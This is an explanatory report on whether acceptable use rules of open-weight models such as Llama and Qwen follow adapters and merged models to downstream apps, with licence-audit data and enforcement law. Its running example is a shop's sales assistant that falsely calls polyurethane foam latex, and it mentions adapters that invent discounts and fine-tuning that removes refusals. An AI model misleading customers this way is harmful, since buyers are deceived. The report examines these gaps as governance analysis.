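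Labels for AI content don't help much with text. Google began requiring political advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic images, audio and video in November 2023, and Meta introduced a similar rule in January 2024. Meta also labels some ads made with its own image tools. These rules cover pictures and sound, so people reading AdLlama's text won't learn from them that a model wrote it.

Enforcement is hard to judge from the companies' own figures. Google reported that it removed 5.1 billion ads and suspended 39.2 million advertiser accounts in 2024, but those figures don't include the ads it missed.

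Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. The documents said Meta banned an advertiser only when its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged many of the other suspects higher rates. Meta called the 10% estimate rough and overly inclusive. The documents concern scams and don't measure how well Meta polices exaggerated product claims. But a system that lets an advertiser continue at 90% certainty of fraud is unlikely to stop a genuine mattress shop over one exaggerated word. Meta also supplies the model that writes some of these ads and earns money when they run.

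Ad review doesn't cover what happens after someone clicks an ad. AdLlama's text has to pass review, but what Javo or Larkfield's assistant tells a visitor on the shop's own site doesn't have to.

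## Licence terms on Hugging Face: do use rules follow an adapter?

A provider's rules apply to a business that runs downloaded weights only through a licence, which must be passed on each time someone modifies and shares the model. Meta intends Llama's use rules to apply to adapters too, but people often leave out the licence documents when they share them. Qwen3, the model family Javo is based on, has a licence with no use rules.

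### From a Llama model to a shop's chat window

Suppose a small firm trains a sales adapter for Llama 4 and posts it on Hugging Face. A hobbyist merges the adapter into Llama's weights and posts the merged model as a single download. Larkfield then uses the merged model to run its chat window.

Anyone who clicks "I Accept", or who uses or distributes any part of Llama, agrees to Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025). The agreement includes Meta's acceptable use policy, so a breach of the policy is also a breach of the licence.

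| Link in the chain | What has to go with it | Who has accepted Meta's terms | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Meta supplies the licence and the use policy | Anyone who downloads it from Meta | – |
| Sales adapter | A copy of the licence, a notice file, "Built with Llama", and a name that starts with "Llama" | The firm that trained it | Anyone can inspect its public page |
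| Merged model | The same | The hobbyist | Anyone can inspect its public page |
| Larkfield's chat assistant | "Built with Llama" on the website or in the documentation | Larkfield, though it could dispute this if it never saw the terms | A customer, employee or rival complains |

The adapter's legal position is the least certain. It contains none of Llama's original weights, so a court might not regard it as a copy or a derivative work. The naming rule covers it more clearly, because that rule applies to any model that someone trains with Llama and then distributes. Meta plainly thinks its rules apply to fine-tuned versions, since it tells developers they may tune Llama for additional languages only if they comply with the licence and the use policy. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a paper on detecting truthfulness in models, likewise advises people who distribute derived models, in its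 licence appendix, to check the base model's terms.

In practice, people who use an adapter may be more likely to see the rules than people who use a merged model. An adapter's user also needs a copy of Llama, and anyone who gets it from Meta has to accept the terms. The merged model needs no other download, so if the hobbyist left out the licence and the Llama name, Larkfield could run it without learning that it came from Llama.

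Some developers pass the rules on. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy*, posted on Hugging Face for the Bode model, repeats Meta's clause on deception almost word for word, with "Bode" in place of "Llama".

That clause bans using the model to "intentionally deceive or mislead others", including through fraud. Larkfield never intended its assistant to describe polyurethane as latex, so the clause probably doesn't cover the claim. But Llama's licence also requires users to comply with applicable law, including consumer laws that don't require intent, so the latex claim could still breach the licence.

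Only Meta could enforce the licence. It could terminate Larkfield's rights, and Larkfield would then have to delete the model and stop using it. Any dispute would go to the courts of California. A customer who bought the wrong mattress is not a party to the licence and would have to rely on consumer law.

Meta never sees Larkfield's conversations, so someone would also have to tell it about the problem. In its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, Meta asks the public to report violations, for example on a page for reporting problems with the model. To do so, the customer would have to discover that the mattress was foam, know that the assistant ran on Llama, and know that Meta accepts complaints. A "Built with Llama" notice would tell the customer which model the assistant used, so a missing notice makes forbidden use harder to report.

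Meta does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to companies with their principal place of business in the EU, so such a company would have a problem before it trained an adapter. People in the EU may still use products that contain these models.

### Qwen and other open models

Alibaba released Qwen3-32B, the base model for Javo, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that permits any use. Anyone who distributes a copy has to include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed, but may put their own terms on their changes. These conditions don't apply to a company that only lets people chat with the model over the internet, because it doesn't distribute a copy. Llama's licence also covers services that contain the model.

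Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that neither the licence terms nor the model cards (the description pages on Hugging Face) refer to it. They argue that Apache 2.0 grants rights too broad to leave room for a separate list of forbidden uses. The policy therefore probably doesn't bind AISO Boost through the licence, and the examples that taught Javo not to invent discounts were the company's own choice.

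Licence terms can differ within a model family. *The Truth Was Never Gone* lists three sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 and a smaller one under a licence for non-commercial research. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under MIT, which, like Apache 2.0, is a standard licence without use restrictions. Google released the weights of Gemma 2 under its own terms. Their prohibited use policy covers content intended to mislead, so it depends on intent, as Meta's clause does.

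Meta has released a newer open-weights model than Llama 4. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it as having 816 billion weights, far more than a mattress shop is likely to need. Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) reports that it also came with conditions. The release doesn't change the terms for adapters that people have already built on Llama.

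Many popular open models do not refer downstream developers to a use policy. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found an explicit licence for 85.0% but a reference to a use policy for only 21.2%.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) covers 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of which had a licence. It reports use restrictions for 12.1% and open-source licences for 61.5%. These must be shares of the licensed models, since 61.5% of 1.7 million is over a million, more than the number with any licence. On that reading, nearly 80,000 models had use restrictions.

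### What the licence audits counted

Researchers led by James Jewitt at Queen's University in Canada have published three audits of licence paperwork, examining what happens to licences between Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share code.

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, so their results are relevant to Qwen's licence but not to Llama's. They started with 1.9 million models and kept those they could link both to a training dataset and to an application whose code loads the model. They then used software to search each project's files for a copyright notice and at least 90% of the licence text.

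| | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Number audited | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Had the full licence text | 4.2% | 91.9% |
| Had the text and a copyright notice | 3.2% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the models lacked the licence text. Large publishers often left it out too. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both the text and a notice. A publisher that omits the text from its own model isn't breaching its licence, but the next developer then has no notice to preserve.

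For the few models with complete paperwork, the researchers then checked 2,104 links to applications. The application included the model's copyright notice in 121 cases (5.75%).

That figure probably understates compliance. Many applications download a model's weights from Hugging Face when they run, so the developer publishes only code that names the model. The Apache licence's notice rules apply to people who distribute copies, and such a developer may not have distributed one. The audit doesn't separate these applications from ones that include the weights.

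An earlier audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), linked 6,999 models to about 136,000 code repositories and compared their licences. It found a conflict in 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 84.9% of those conflicts, the model had an AI licence, the category that includes Llama's, and the application had a permissive one such as MIT, which allows almost any use. Only 0.4% of applications kept the AI licence of the model they used.

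However, an MIT label on the application does not necessarily breach Llama's licence. The licence requires Larkfield to pass on Meta's terms with Llama, but not to publish its own code under them. The audit's rules allow for this, but still require the original terms to appear somewhere in the application. Without that one pattern, the conflict rate falls from 35.5% to 5.3%. Under a European Commission compatibility table that has no rules for AI licences, 3.2% of links conflict. Most of the 35.5% figure therefore depends on how one reads AI licences and whether the application needed to include them.

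The most recent audit, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), found the same tendency in a different sample of 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. AI licences carried over in 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licences carried over through 95.1% of complete chains. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence with use restrictions, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a known licence did not keep that type of licence. Someone who builds on one of those applications may never learn about the restrictions. The sample includes only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, so these rates may not hold for other models.

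None of the audits measured forbidden use, because the researchers checked labels and files rather than what the applications told people. Whether a shop displays the notices that Meta requires doesn't show whether its assistant describes the mattresses accurately. Larkfield, for example, could display every notice while its assistant sells polyurethane as latex. The audits also cover only public code, and a shop would normally keep its sales assistant's software private.

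McDuff and colleagues say tools for tracking whether people follow use restrictions are "severely lacking". Software can often find where a developer uses a model, but it is much worse at finding out why. Unlike a company that hosts the model, Meta has neither the assistant's replies nor the product sheet to check them against.

### Can a provider enforce its rules?

No provider is known to have enforced its use policy against someone else's fine-tuned version of an open model. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that no model maker had sought damages or a court order for a breach of such terms. They had seen only some account suspensions, which don't stop anyone from using weights they have already downloaded. The later studies by Chae and colleagues and by Jewitt's team don't describe a case either, although none of these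 studies set out to search court records.

Providers could be handling violations privately, but they have disclosed little about enforcement. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), only three of ten leading developers explained how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that Meta could win a case like Larkfield's. Open-source software licences are enforceable because the author owns a copyright in the code. A user who breaks the conditions loses permission to copy it, and the author can sue for infringement even if the two never made a contract. But copyright protects human authorship, and a model's weights are numbers that a training program produced. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, Meta can't sue for infringement when a user breaks its conditions.

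Meta could fall back on contract law, which binds only people who agreed to the terms. The firm that clicked "I Accept" before training its adapter is bound, but Larkfield may not be if it downloaded a merged model without the licence. Under Meta's licence, use counts as agreement, but Chae and colleagues note that American courts have generally been sceptical of linked terms that a user had no real notice of.

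Even a valid contract might fail, because federal copyright law can override a contract claim that would restrict the copying of material that copyright leaves free. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on deceptive use is more likely to survive than a ban on building rival models, because it concerns the harm someone does with the model rather than the copying. Their argument about weights is also untested, since no court has settled whether copyright covers model weights.

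Computer-crime law is unlikely to substitute for licence terms. If Larkfield used fine-tuning to remove a model's refusal to pressure customers, Henderson and Lemley think it would be a stretch to call that hacking, because the provider had already given Larkfield the entire model.

Companies may also have reasons not to sue. Many train their models on material copied from other websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so winning a case over their own terms could help those websites sue them. Meta would also struggle to show what it lost if a mattress shop misled its own customers.

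### Are the clauses worth having?

Chae and colleagues argue that, even without a lawsuit, a clear policy on use can set expectations, support complaints and give a hosting site grounds to act. McDuff and colleagues offer evidence that developers want use restrictions. In 14 months, people used their online tool to assemble 308 licences from standard clauses, and clauses on disinformation were among the most popular. This demand doesn't show that the clauses change how anyone uses a model.

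Many open-source developers object to use rules on principle, because they believe anyone should be free to run software for any purpose. Henderson and Lemley worry that such terms can discourage legitimate research, and that policymakers may rely on them before any court has tested them. When the US government asked in 2024 whether open models could harm people's rights, Meta cited the Llama 2 use policy in its answer. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses to prohibit.

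Their case is strong for sales, where legislatures have already done so. A regulator can act against the latex claim without proving that Larkfield accepted Meta's licence. A use policy might still help against a firm that publishes an adapter designed to invent discounts. That firm would have accepted the terms itself, its intent would be easier to show, and Meta could complain before any shop used the adapter.

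### Keeping the rules attached

Missing documentation is the easiest problem to fix. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for listing software components, can already describe models and datasets, but *Don't Trust the Label* notes that nothing fills in these records automatically. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* also introduced LicenseRec, a program that treats licences as sets of permissions, duties and prohibitions. LicenseRec found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications. But it relies on accurate labels, and it can't fix a conflict such as a shop using a model licensed only for research.

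Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models, with a use policy attached as an exhibit. This would end the contradiction between Qwen's licence and its usage policy. It would not solve the problem Henderson and Lemley describe, because the new licence would still depend on either a copyright in the weights or a contract with each user.

Better records of a model's origins would have helped Larkfield. Hugging Face lets an uploader name the base model, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that only 29.6% of models had one listed, though some of the others are original models with no base to name. Chae and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed model cards, which would reveal tampering, and software that copies the record into each new version. *Don't Trust the Label* recommends that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of earlier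 components and warn about conflicts. A warning on the hobbyist's page could have told Larkfield that the merged model came from Llama, but none of these measures would cover an adapter that its owner never uploads.

Fingerprinting could identify a model even when the record is missing. In one version, the provider trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then tries that prompt on a suspect chatbot. If the fingerprint survived the sales training, Meta could type the prompt into Larkfield's chat window and learn that the assistant runs on Llama. Meta would still need evidence of a forbidden use, so it could ask about mattresses and compare the replies with the product page. But someone would have to suspect the shop first. Testing every shop's chat window would cost far more than Meta is likely to spend on false claims about mattress foam. McDuff and colleagues consider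 fingerprints, and watermarks that mark a model's output, promising but not yet a workable way to trace models.

Hosting sites have the most direct power over public copies. Chae and colleagues propose that these sites remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to documented misuse. A site wouldn't need to prove that anyone owns the weights, because it controls its own pages. Removal would work better against an adapter whose page advertises fake discounts than against an ordinary sales adapter that occasionally causes a false claim, because the ordinary adapter looks harmless until a shop uses it. Removing the page also wouldn't stop Larkfield's copy from running.
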